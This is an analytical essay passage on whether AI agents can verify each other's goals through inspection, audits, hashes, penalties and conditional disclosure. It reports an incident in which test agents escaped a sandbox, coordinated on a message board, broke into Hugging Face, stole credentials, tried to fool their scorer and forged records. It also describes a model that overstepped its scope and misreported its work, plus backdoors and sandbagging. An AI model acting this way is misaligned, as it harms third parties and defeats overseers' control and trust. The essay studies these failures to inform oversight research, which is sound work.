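Several results from 2026 support Amodei's side. Gurnee and colleagues examined the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in reward models. "Reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words read from its internal states at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a version without the planted objective. This suggests that a goal can be detectable even in situations where it doesn't affect behaviour, so A might not have to guess the situation in which B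 would act on it. Auditing agents using natural-language autoencoders also found that model's objective without access to its training data, which the human team in the original game had failed to do.

In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker, even before the message contained any plausible clue. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to guess that some of the training data paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. They could check this guess without relying on the tool, and they found such data.

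The same experiments also support Nanda. Gurnee and colleagues knew which objective they were looking for when they counted "reward" and "bias", which appeared among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat". Someone without that knowledge would have to notice the suspicious words unaided. In a related test on a model trained to cheat at programming, words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared on ordinary coding requests. These words were already common after the model had read documents about cheating, before the reinforcement training in which it learned to cheat on a large share of its tasks. Such words could therefore reflect what a model has learned about, and not only what it intends.

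Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model with a backdoor may be unable to put its trigger into words, in which case a tool that translates activations into words might miss the trigger.

Nanda was impressed by the J-space results and expects the method to be moderately useful for auditing Google's Gemini models, mainly by suggesting explanations for investigators to test. He also expects many false alarms and doubts that the method will catch everything important, which he says basically no existing technique does. Gurnee and colleagues also decline to claim that monitoring the J-space is enough, or that every sophisticated plan must appear there.

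The two positions are closer than they sound, because detecting most problems is a lower standard than certifying that an agent has none. As an invented example, suppose that one agent in ten in B's position plans to cheat, and that a tool flags 90 per cent of those and 4 per cent of the others. If the tool doesn't flag B, the chance that B plans to cheat falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. That might be low enough for a loan of processors tonight, but not for a decision in which one betrayal would be disastrous. If the tool does flag B, there is still a 29 per cent chance that B is honest.

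Nobody knows the real rates for plans that no researcher planted, because researchers can't observe the truth they would need to check a reading against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the same point about a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

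## What developers with complete access have failed to foresee

Nobody can check in advance whether inspectors have correctly read a plan that no one deliberately planted in a model, but the model's later behaviour can show whether they understood it. Developers are the best people to study because they have the code, weights and machines of their own models, which is everything that full inspection gives A, as well as the training data, which A lacks. If complete access were enough to predict an agent, its behaviour would seldom surprise its developer.

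To OpenAI's surprise, agents it was testing broke into another company's systems in July 2026. In September, OpenAI shelved a new model that did not reliably stay within the limits users had set.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. They collected passwords and keys, and copied some private data and code.

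The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use a security flaw. Each agent attacks a practice target and retrieves a piece of data, called the flag, to prove it got in. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

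In the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the warning signs begin in the spring:

- On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes, and the server became a message board.
- By 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board.
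- On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. Staff found that someone had taken administrator's control of it, rebuilt it and let the tests resume on 7 July.

The incident response leaders had not understood that agents were talking to one another or why it mattered. On 8 July, agents started a new message board on the rebuilt server.

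Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alarm about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems prompted a separate investigation, and a day later staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI therefore identified its agents nine days after the break-in began, using the sort of traces that would identify any intruder and without inspecting the models.

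### How investigators inferred the motive

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

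The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had encrypted it and locked it away. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its *reasoning text*, the notes a model writes to itself while it works. Reasoning text is closer to the model's thinking than a finished answer is, but it is still the model's output, and reading it requires no access to weights or activations.

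About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of those that looked for a way to cheat had an impossible task, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not give them the flag. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So they needed to know how the scorer worked, and they hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier tests that would show them.

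Wijk and colleagues had a language model examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label the reasons each one gave. Most agents gave several:

| Reason in the reasoning text | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
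| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The language model judged that about 60 agents were motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 mainly by solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and they think the two motives often overlapped. Most of the agents' work on the board before the attack went into fooling the scorer, which also fits the investigators' conclusion.

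The break-in is consistent with wanting the answers or with wanting to fool the scorer, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest. But an agent that wants answers can stop once it has them, and many of these agents went on to tamper with their own records, which an agent trying to fool the scorer has reason to do. The reasoning text was the best evidence of which motive they had.

OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had computed. Someone who knew the agents' goal and how the scorer worked would have predicted that they would do this. To predict the attack, that person would also have needed to know about a false belief the agents had formed from a paper they found during the test.

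Even "pass my own task" only roughly described the agents' goal. Some risked failing so that others could learn something. One still had a very large budget left when the others urged it to end its run early and report what the scorer did. It hesitated, then wrote "Sacrifice rational" and agreed.

Many agents also recognised that they did not have permission to carry out the attack. One refused to take part for that reason, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Such objections very rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. The "BUT" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal states had similarly little effect. An inspector who correctly identified a rule against hacking represented in the research model might still have mispredicted what the model would do.

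The evidence has weaknesses. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. These readers made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but could not rule it out. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had also faked part of the record, so the log showed one command while the machine ran another. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests. Full inspection would rule out forged records, but A would still have as much material to read and might have to delegate it in the same way.

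### What the training records showed afterwards

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of records from training and testing to find out where the behaviour came from. Cheating had become more common over time in the training runs behind the research model, and in one of those runs agents had also probed computer systems outside the task more often. For example, one agent had to set a post on a practice website to a particular time, but the site had no way to do this. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and earned the reward. In one of the training runs, agents that were not supposed to communicate messaged each other about as often throughout, but serious cases, such as passing on data, rose sharply.

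OpenAI believes the messaging came from training with an official teamwork tool, where cooperating with other agents helped. If so, it resembles the goal misgeneralisation of the CoinRun agent.

The agents' behaviour also depended on their circumstances. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test's 898 tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were also more likely to end up on the board. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than a hundredth of its earlier level when a model ran with the software and system prompt of a commercial product. An inspector with only the weights could not have known which rate to expect.

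Hundreds of agents turned to attacking Hugging Face in response to context that consisted largely of messages from other agents and did not exist when the test began. Someone who ran a single duplicate of the research model on an impossible task might have seen it look for a way to cheat, but would not have seen it join a group of 700. Reproducing that would have required running many copies that could communicate with each other. OpenAI's test was in effect such a simulation, and it harmed another company because the sandbox leaked. A would face the same risk if it gave its duplicate of B real tools.

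### Two releases judged by behaviour

Developers usually release a new model with a *system card*, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks and the tests used to assess them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and claimed it was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's launch summary, *Safety overview* (2026), gives two kinds of evidence for this. In a new set of tests, Astra was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its programming agent, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol.

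Both kinds of evidence concern behaviour. The claim also only compares Astra with Sol, putting its rate of overstepping at half that of a model whose copies had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the improvement significant but doesn't estimate in the overview how often Astra will still overstep. It evidently doesn't regard the tests as a guarantee, since it uses considerable computing power to monitor all outside customers' use of Astra with tools.

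OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning text is less reliable for monitoring than Sol's, because Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Flags may therefore have dropped partly because the monitor missed some misconduct, although OpenAI found the problem mainly in tests where it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning text.

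Less than four weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation. It tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. It also fell short in reporting its work to users, and in some tests gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

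The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model as better at complex tasks and less inclined to give up before finishing. The two changes may be related, since an agent that pushes past obstacles will sometimes push past a limit that its user meant it to respect. The research model in the Hugging Face incident was also unusually persistent.

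OpenAI based its decision on tests of behaviour, as far as it has explained it. The tests showed that the model overstepped but not why, and Digital Trends reports that OpenAI still has to investigate what caused the decline, even though it has the complete weights of both versions to compare. OpenAI had also just reported that staying within scope was one of GPT-6 Astra's strengths, but that strength did not carry over reliably to the next version. A would face the same problem whenever B's developer updated B, and would have to repeat its tests each time.

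Evidence from inside a model has been more useful for explaining surprises than for predicting them. At Anthropic, descriptions of activations helped explain why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, but only after it had started doing so. Similar descriptions may eventually explain what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Careless inspection or a limit on inspection

The Hugging Face incident is a weak test of what full inspection can do, because OpenAI didn't inspect its research model fully. Staff saw the message board in May and again in June, and in July they knew that agents had probably taken control of a server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI had been monitoring reasoning text for some time, but mainly when its staff used models for programming, and much less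 in research runs like this one. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI's report also doesn't describe any earlier search of the research model's weights or activations for a tendency to break out of a test, so the incident can't show that such a search would have failed. It does show that a developer can have complete access to a model's weights and activations, and a record of its reasoning, without learning what the model is disposed to do. Someone has to examine that material for the relevant tendency and act on what they find.

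However, better monitoring would have answered a narrower question than A's. It would have revealed the agents' current plan once they had begun to communicate and look for a way out, and a day's warning is enough for a company that can switch its agents off. But nobody could have used it in June, before the test, to predict that most agents on such a board would join an attack.

The training records might have helped an inspector foresee the attack. Cheating and probing were both increasing, and an inspector who noticed this could reasonably have predicted that the research model would look for a way out of an impossible test, though the scale of the attack would have been harder to predict. OpenAI also found these trends when it already knew what kind of behaviour to look for, and it acknowledges that hindsight improved its searches. An inspector in June would have had to find the important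 patterns among millions of records without that help.

The objection is weaker for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI tested for a known problem before release and found it. The lack of an explanation for the problem is weak evidence of any deeper limit, since the press reports appeared within about a day of the announcement and OpenAI may find the cause later.

The research model could provide a better test of what inspection can achieve. OpenAI still has its weights in restricted storage, and nobody planted its tendency to cheat and cooperate with other agents, so the main doubt about experiments with planted objectives does not apply. Auditors could receive the weights and training records from before July and try to predict what the model would do in ExploitGym. Most people in the field already know what it did, so the auditors might have to be AI agents whose training data ends before the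 attack. If they failed with plenty of time and computing power, that would be much stronger evidence that inspection has limits than anything in the present record.

### Why incidents can't give a rate of surprise

When a developer correctly predicts that a model will stay within its limits, there is usually nothing to investigate and no one writes a report. Some misconduct also goes unnoticed. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. Counting incidents therefore can't show how often developers are right or wrong, and it could overstate or understate their errors.

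OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and about 700 of them, a few per cent at most, attacked Hugging Face. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined the attack. Joining looks like a rare lapse when measured across all the agents, but the rate among those 533 suggests a strong disposition that needs particular circumstances. A tester who drew situations at random from the whole run would mostly have seen agents that never found the board.

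Wijk and colleagues worked from transcripts that OpenAI had selected for containing traces of the attack or the board. They learned a great deal about the agents that took part, but did not learn how other agents with impossible tasks behaved. OpenAI also set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that OpenAI did not remove anything else important to their conclusions without disclosing it. Their remit did not include determining whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

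METR has proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. A complete log would give the number of incidents, and dividing that by the number of tasks the agents carried out would give a rate. To measure foresight, developers would also have to record what they expect of each model before they run it. OpenAI has already published a prediction of sorts, the simulation in which Astra received half as many serious flags as Sol, and it now monitors Astra's tool use for outside customers. It could publish a comparison of the simulation and the monitoring results, whether or not the prediction held.

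## What verified inspection adds to trust between two AI agents

Unlike a developer running its own model, A can't be sure which model B is running when they first meet. B's company might show A one model and run another, or a chip might contain a circuit that lets an outsider take over. Full inspection removes these doubts. How much that helps depends on how serious they were and on how much A still doubts the model that B is confirmed to be running.

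### What ending the trust regress settles

After a verified inspection, A would know that B has no *remote switch*, a hidden instruction or circuit through which an outsider could take control. Otherwise, A could understand B's goals perfectly and still lose its processors to whoever holds the switch. The inspection could still miss a trigger in B's weights, because no single instruction or circuit corresponds to one.

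A would also know that nobody had substituted another model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a practical way to check this. The chip running the model computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the model's code and weights, and signs it with a secret key. An inspector then compares the fingerprint taken during testing with one taken during normal use. If a single weight out of a trillion differs, the fingerprints won't match. Substitution can happen in good faith, since developers often modify a model between outside evaluation and release.

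Because the model is genuine, A has a faithful copy of B and can apply what it learns from testing the copy to B. If B's company had supplied a doctored copy, even a million clean trials would be no evidence of how B behaves.

A would also know whether B was a copy of itself. If the weights were identical, every test that A's company had run on A would also count as a test of B. The two would still have different clients and system prompts, so B might do things that A has never done. They would also share the same flaws, including any that stop A from noticing the others.

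### How much confidence this buys

An invented example puts these gains next to what A still doesn't know. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has tampered with B's code, chips or files, and that tampering always leads to betrayal. If nobody has tampered, there is still a 15 per cent chance that the genuine model would keep the processors. With *t* for the chance of tampering and *b* for the chance that the genuine model betrays A, the chance that A gets its processors back is

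(1 − *t*)(1 − *b*) = 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5 per cent.

A perfect inspection that finds no tampering reduces *t* to zero, which raises A's confidence to 85 per cent. The other 15 per cent is doubt about the genuine model, and proof that the model is genuine does not reduce it.

Suppose A then audits B's goals with a method that catches 70 per cent of agents that would betray A and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest ones. Out of 1,000 genuine agents, 850 are honest, and 765 of those pass, as do 45 of the 150 betrayers. An agent that passes is therefore honest with probability 765/810, or 94.4 per cent. If the audit catches only 20 per cent of betrayers, 120 of them pass and the probability is 765/885, or 86.4 per cent, barely above the 85 per cent after inspection alone.

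Whether that is enough depends on the stakes. If a kept deal gains A 1 and a betrayal costs it 9, relying on B pays on average when

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 9, which means *p* > 0.9,

where *p* is the probability that B keeps the deal. At 85 per cent A should refuse, so here even a perfect inspection would not change its decision. A should accept an agent that passes the better audit and refuse one that passes only the worse audit. To make the difference, an audit with this rate of false alarms has to catch more than about 43 per cent of betrayers. AuditBench's auditors, who had an easier task, averaged above or below that figure depending on how a model had learned its behaviour.

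Even the better audit captures less than half of the possible benefit. By dealing only with agents that pass, A gains an average of 0.36 for each genuine agent it meets, compared with 0.85 if it could always tell honest agents from betrayers. If both agents need assurance, B must also audit A, which reduces the benefit further. If both audits wrongly flag 10 per cent of honest agents and their errors are independent, two honest agents will both pass only 81 per cent of the time.

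The results are quite different if A starts with other doubts. The table shows A's confidence, in per cent, when inspection finds no tampering and B passes the better audit. We assume that a company that has tampered always shows auditors a clean model, so the audit reveals nothing about tampering.

| Chance of tampering | Chance that the genuine model betrays | No checks | Inspection only | Audit only | Both |
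|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 76.5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 94.4 |
| 1 | 15 | 84.2 | 85.0 | 93.5 | 94.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 88.2 | 98.0 | 89.4 | 99.3 |
| 30 | 5 | 66.5 | 95.0 | 68.8 | 98.3 |
| 10 | 40 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 73.6 | 81.8 |

Inspection adds more than an audit when tampering is likely and the genuine model is probably honest. With a 30 per cent chance of tampering and a 5 per cent chance of betrayal, inspection alone adds 28.5 percentage points to A's confidence, and an audit alone adds about two. On its own, no audit can raise A's confidence above 1 − *t*, so if the chance of tampering is 10 per cent or more, A can't rely on B at these stakes without an inspection. Likewise, inspection alone can't raise A's confidence above 1 − *b*. If B ran on a well-known commercial service that many others had already checked, the chance of tampering might be only 1 per cent, and inspection would add less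 than a point.

The two doubts may also be connected. A company willing to rig its chips would probably be willing to train a treacherous model, so clean chips should make A a little more confident about the model as well. But if B's company expects an inspection, it may train the model to betray A instead of tampering with the chips. If every company that would have tampered did this, the chance that a genuine model betrays A would rise from 15 to 23.5 per cent. After a perfect inspection, A's confidence would be back at 76.5 per cent. The better audit would raise it to 90.7 per cent, which is only just enough.

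### Whether AIs could verify each other's goals

Some early writers on AI expected advanced systems to avoid most of these difficulties. In *trade or merge?*, an online mailing list message, Dai (2008) compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that want to do the same. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but have to keep paying to make managers and staff work for the common aim.

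Two AIs might escape both kinds of cost. They could build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their *utility functions*, which score each outcome by how much an agent prefers it:

*U* = *wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂.

They would then give it everything they own. The merged agent would control all 1,000 processors and give them to whichever jobs added most to *U*, so it would have no promise to keep at 06:00. Each original AI would have to check the new one only during its construction, which seemed to Dai much easier than verifying what source code an existing AI is running. He suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

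Watching the construction would end the trust regress, but it would establish the new agent's goal only if the builders could write *U* into it, and nobody knows how to do that with weights. If two companies trained a joint agent, both would at least have its training data, whereas A lacks B's training data when it inspects B. They would still have to find out what goal the training had produced.

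Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that learned agents will be transparent enough for such schemes. (The paper is a version of the taxonomy that compares neural networks with a worm, and was published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation.) AI has advanced mainly through training ever larger systems and much less through understanding the principles of thought, so advanced agents may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. They might even be worse than people at establishing trust, because people share an evolutionary history that adapted them to social life, while two AIs trained by different methods may have little in common.

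Leskelä also suggests that superhuman agents might understand intelligence well enough to rebuild themselves in a readable form, and that the prospect of more trade would give them a reason to do so. In that case, AIs would be bad at making credible commitments at first and become good at it later. But an agent could secretly change something in its surroundings before rebuilding itself. For instance, B could arrange for an outside service to message it at five in the morning telling it to keep the processors, and inspecting B would not reveal this.

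A more optimistic reply is that agents won't need to rebuild themselves, because an advanced AI will read another network far better than people can. On this view, scrutinising a network may be easier than hiding an intention in one. Language models are rapidly getting better at reading small networks, which gives the idea some support, and people's failures to read networks are weak evidence of what a superhuman reader could do.

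But greater skill doesn't reduce the number of possible prompts, and the same advances would help a developer who wanted to hide something. The optimistic view is most convincing when the reader is far more capable than the agent it reads. Mutual assurance requires A and B to read each other, and they can't each be far more capable than the other.

One solution is an *arbitrator*, a third system with much more computing power that judges whether agents mean to keep their commitments. Leskelä suggests that several agents could build it together so that none of them could secretly bias it. It would probably have to consider an agent's origins, history and small inconsistencies as well as its network. It would also be expensive, and the agents would pay for it only if the extra trade were worth more than the cost.

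An easier option is for agents to vouch for one another. A might trust a third agent, C, because they share components, and C might trust B because they have worked together for years. But confidence falls with each link. If each link were 94.4 per cent reliable and the errors were independent, two links would be about 89 per cent reliable, which is too low for the deal in the example.

### Letting a readable program keep the promise

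A needs to know B's goals only because B decides at 06:00 whether to return the processors. The two companies could give that decision to a short program that holds the access keys and whose only rule is to end all of B's jobs on A's processors at 06:00 and return control to A. An inspector can read all of such a program, or all of a simple network that a language model has written for the job.

Full inspection is especially valuable here because a backdoor in the compiler or chip could disable the rule. Once A has ruled that out and confirmed that B can't change or bypass the program, it has almost no reason to doubt that the processors will come back. In the invented example, A would be 90 per cent confident after delegation without inspection, because someone might have tampered with the machine. Inspection would raise that to nearly 100 per cent.

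But the program guarantees only what its rule covers. B could copy A's data before returning the processors on time, or leave software on them that slows the next morning's work. Leskelä has a similar doubt about dividing an AI into modules that others can inspect, because the agent might defect "by using seemingly trustworthy modules in underhanded ways". A would need another rule for each such trick it could think of.

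A fixed rule also can't use judgement. If B's job needed one more minute and A had no use for the processors until seven, both companies would gain from an extension, but the program would end the job anyway. Some promises, such as treating a client's data with care or sharing unexpected costs fairly, can't be written as a short program. For these, A still depends on B's disposition.

### Inspection on conditions

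Inspection makes B easier to trust, but B's company may refuse it for honest reasons, because A could use what it learns to exploit B. A would see the instructions B has from its client, perhaps including the highest price the client would pay. With B's weights, A could also search for strings of text that manipulate B, as researchers have done with open models.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) show in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* how this can prevent an agreement. In their example, two countries are close to war over a territory. Country 1 proposes a way to divide it, and if Country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. It also doesn't know which of two places is Country 2's weak point, and considers each equally likely.

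Country 1 would lose more from a sneak attack that missed Country 2's weak point than it would gain from one that hit it. If the gain were 2 and the loss 3 (invented figures), an attack at even odds would lose 0.5 on average, so Country 1 wouldn't risk one. But inspectors sent to assess Country 2's army would also find the weak point, so a strong Country 2 may refuse to let them in. If Country 1 thinks its rival is probably weak, it offers too little, and the two go to war even though both could have done better with a settlement.

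DiGiovanni and Clifton, also at the Center on Long-Term Risk, propose a device that discloses information only if certain conditions are met. Country 2 would admit the inspectors only if Country 1 had already committed to the agreed division and to leaving the weak point alone. If Country 1's device were any different, Country 2 would disclose nothing and punish Country 1. They prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get while the others were punishing it, including those that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off.

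In its simplest form, the device recognises only the exact devices it expects, which makes it as fragile as Tennenholtz's program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe a program that runs the other player's program to see whether it would disclose and cooperate. To stop the two from running each other forever, each discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and a shared source of random numbers makes them do so together. This leaves the program slightly exploitable. A player who submits a different program can gain at most

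*u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 1 per cent, the limit is about 2 per cent of *u*.

Reading a program's code may reveal the secrets the program is meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent put a copy of itself into a secure box. Inside, the copies can read each other completely, but they can report only what the agents' devices allow. If a copy tries to send anything that another agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. Agent A's copy could audit agent B's in such a box and report only whether B had passed.

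The method requires each agent to prove that the code it has shared governs its behaviour, and full inspection would provide that proof. Each agent must also recognise the other's commitment. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that commitments may be implicit in a network's weights, so separately trained agents can't understand them unless their developers have coordinated. A and B could avoid this by writing the conditions as readable programs, but any decisions the programs left to the networks would be as uncertain as before.

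### Penalties

A can also accept more doubt about B if A would lose less from a betrayal. Suppose B's company leaves a deposit worth 5 with someone both sides trust, who pays it to A if the processors aren't back by 06:00. A would then lose 4 instead of 9 from a betrayal, so it needs to be only 80 per cent sure that B will return them on time. A perfect inspection made A 85 per cent sure, so A no longer needs an audit of B's goals.

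The deposit may also deter B. In the one-night Prisoner's Dilemma from open-source game theory, B gains 2 by keeping the processors if A returns what it borrowed, and 1 if A doesn't. If B is sure to be fined for keeping them, a fine of more than 2 makes returning them the better choice whatever A does. If only half of betrayals lead to a fine, the fine has to be more than 4.

Fines deter only agents that take them into account, not an agent that keeps processors out of habit or because it has confused two time zones. One of the agents in the Hugging Face incident knowingly sacrificed its own result to help the others, so a penalty on that result might not have stopped it. Fining B's developer may work better, because the developer has the training records, can retrain the model, and would have a reason to look for problems that A couldn't find.

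An outcome is also much easier to judge than an intention. Whoever holds the deposit only has to check whether the processors were back by six. But both sides must accept the holder's power to punish. Leskelä expects agents with unusual preferences to be more willing to accept an arbitrator that only verifies commitments, since it couldn't punish them. Penalties also fail if the damage exceeds what the offender could ever pay, or if a betrayal would leave nobody able to collect.

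### When an inspection expires

An inspection shows what B was like at one moment. B's chips may stay the same for years, but its weights change whenever the developer updates the model, and its context changes with every message.

Suppose B's developer updates it every month, and each new version has an independent 5 per cent chance of being one that would betray A. The chance that all twelve versions in a year are honest is 0.95¹², or about 54 per cent. An update can damage the quality a partner relies on, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

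A hash makes such a change easy to detect. The companies could agree that the loan ends as soon as B's fingerprint changes, or that B will keep using the inspected weights until it ends. For longer deals, Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure record of a model's versions, which could prove that a new version differs from an inspected one by no more than an agreed amount. But a small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour, as it does with backdoored adapters, so A would still need to repeat its tests.

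B can't prevent its developer from changing it, and there are good reasons it shouldn't be able to. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai raised the related difficulty that an AI that people can shut down or alter may be unable to merge with one that doesn't allow this. Even for a simple loan, A needs a promise from B's company as well as from B, because the company could replace B at any time.

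The companies can freeze B's weights for the night, but B's context has to change as it works. A late message from the client could still change B's plan without changing the fingerprint of its weights. The companies could block messages to B about the loan, but B might then miss legitimate ones, such as A asking for the processors back early.

It isn't obvious which part of B made the promise. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, a sample policy for companies that want their models to be able to trust them, leaves open whether the party to a deal is the weights, one running copy with its prompt, or a larger system made up of many copies. If it is the weights, every later copy is bound by the promise, including copies that work for A's competitors. If it is one running copy, the copy that made a standing agreement may no longer exist after the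 session ends.

Repeated testing can also undermine trust. Forethought points out that developers routinely put models into invented situations, so a model that receives a genuine offer may reasonably suspect an experiment. Suppose A runs its duplicate of B through 999 simulated nights for every real one. If B knows this and can't tell them apart, it should put the chance that any given night is real at one in a thousand. B would then have little reason to save a betrayal for the real night, which makes A's tests more informative. But B would also have little reason to believe A's promises, and mutual assurance depends on those too.

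### What proposals for international agreements would verify

Governments would face many of the same problems if they agreed to limit AI and wanted to check that everyone complied. Researchers have worked out in some detail how they might do it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND that had not yet gone through formal peer review, describe six largely independent sources of evidence:

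- security features built into AI chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things such as power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence services.

They think each of these could eventually verify compliance by itself, although states could probably evade the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. When we assume full inspection, we assume those problems are already solved.

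The checks would establish which models, data and code a developer had used, so that inspectors could run the right tests on them. If an agreement required every large model to score below a certain level on a test of dangerous abilities, inspectors could confirm that the developer had tested the actual model and reported the true score. Baker and colleagues leave it to other researchers to determine whether a low score means that the model is safe, and they don't cover how to punish violations.

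Baker and colleagues consider activities on a much larger scale than a deal between two agents. These activities use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and inspectors would check them periodically. The methods might not detect a small violation, and a dispute over 500 processors on one night would be far below their threshold.

Scher and Thiergart are equally cautious about what an authentic test would prove. They think that showing the tested model is the one in use is nearly a solved problem in principle, although existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government. But they write that even if engineers solved this completely, verifying many important properties of AI systems "may remain elusive". Evaluators don't always know what to test for, and some risks appear only when a model interacts with the world. It may also be impossible to guarantee reliable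 tests of a sufficiently advanced model that underperforms on purpose.

They also suggest building AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. In 2024 they thought this was probably feasible for the systems of that time, given a few years of work. They thought it might be extremely difficult for more advanced systems, because it would require solving much of the general problem of giving AI the intended goals. A treaty could require this disposition, but inspectors trying to confirm it in a model would have the same trouble that A has with B.

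Whistleblowers and interviews could supply evidence that a full inspection of the files would miss. Someone who helped train B might know that it had cheated on its training tasks, or that its developer had tried and failed to remove a fault. A could ask B's developer for permission to question the staff and for access to the training data. Training data proved decisive in the audit of Anthropic's chocolate model.
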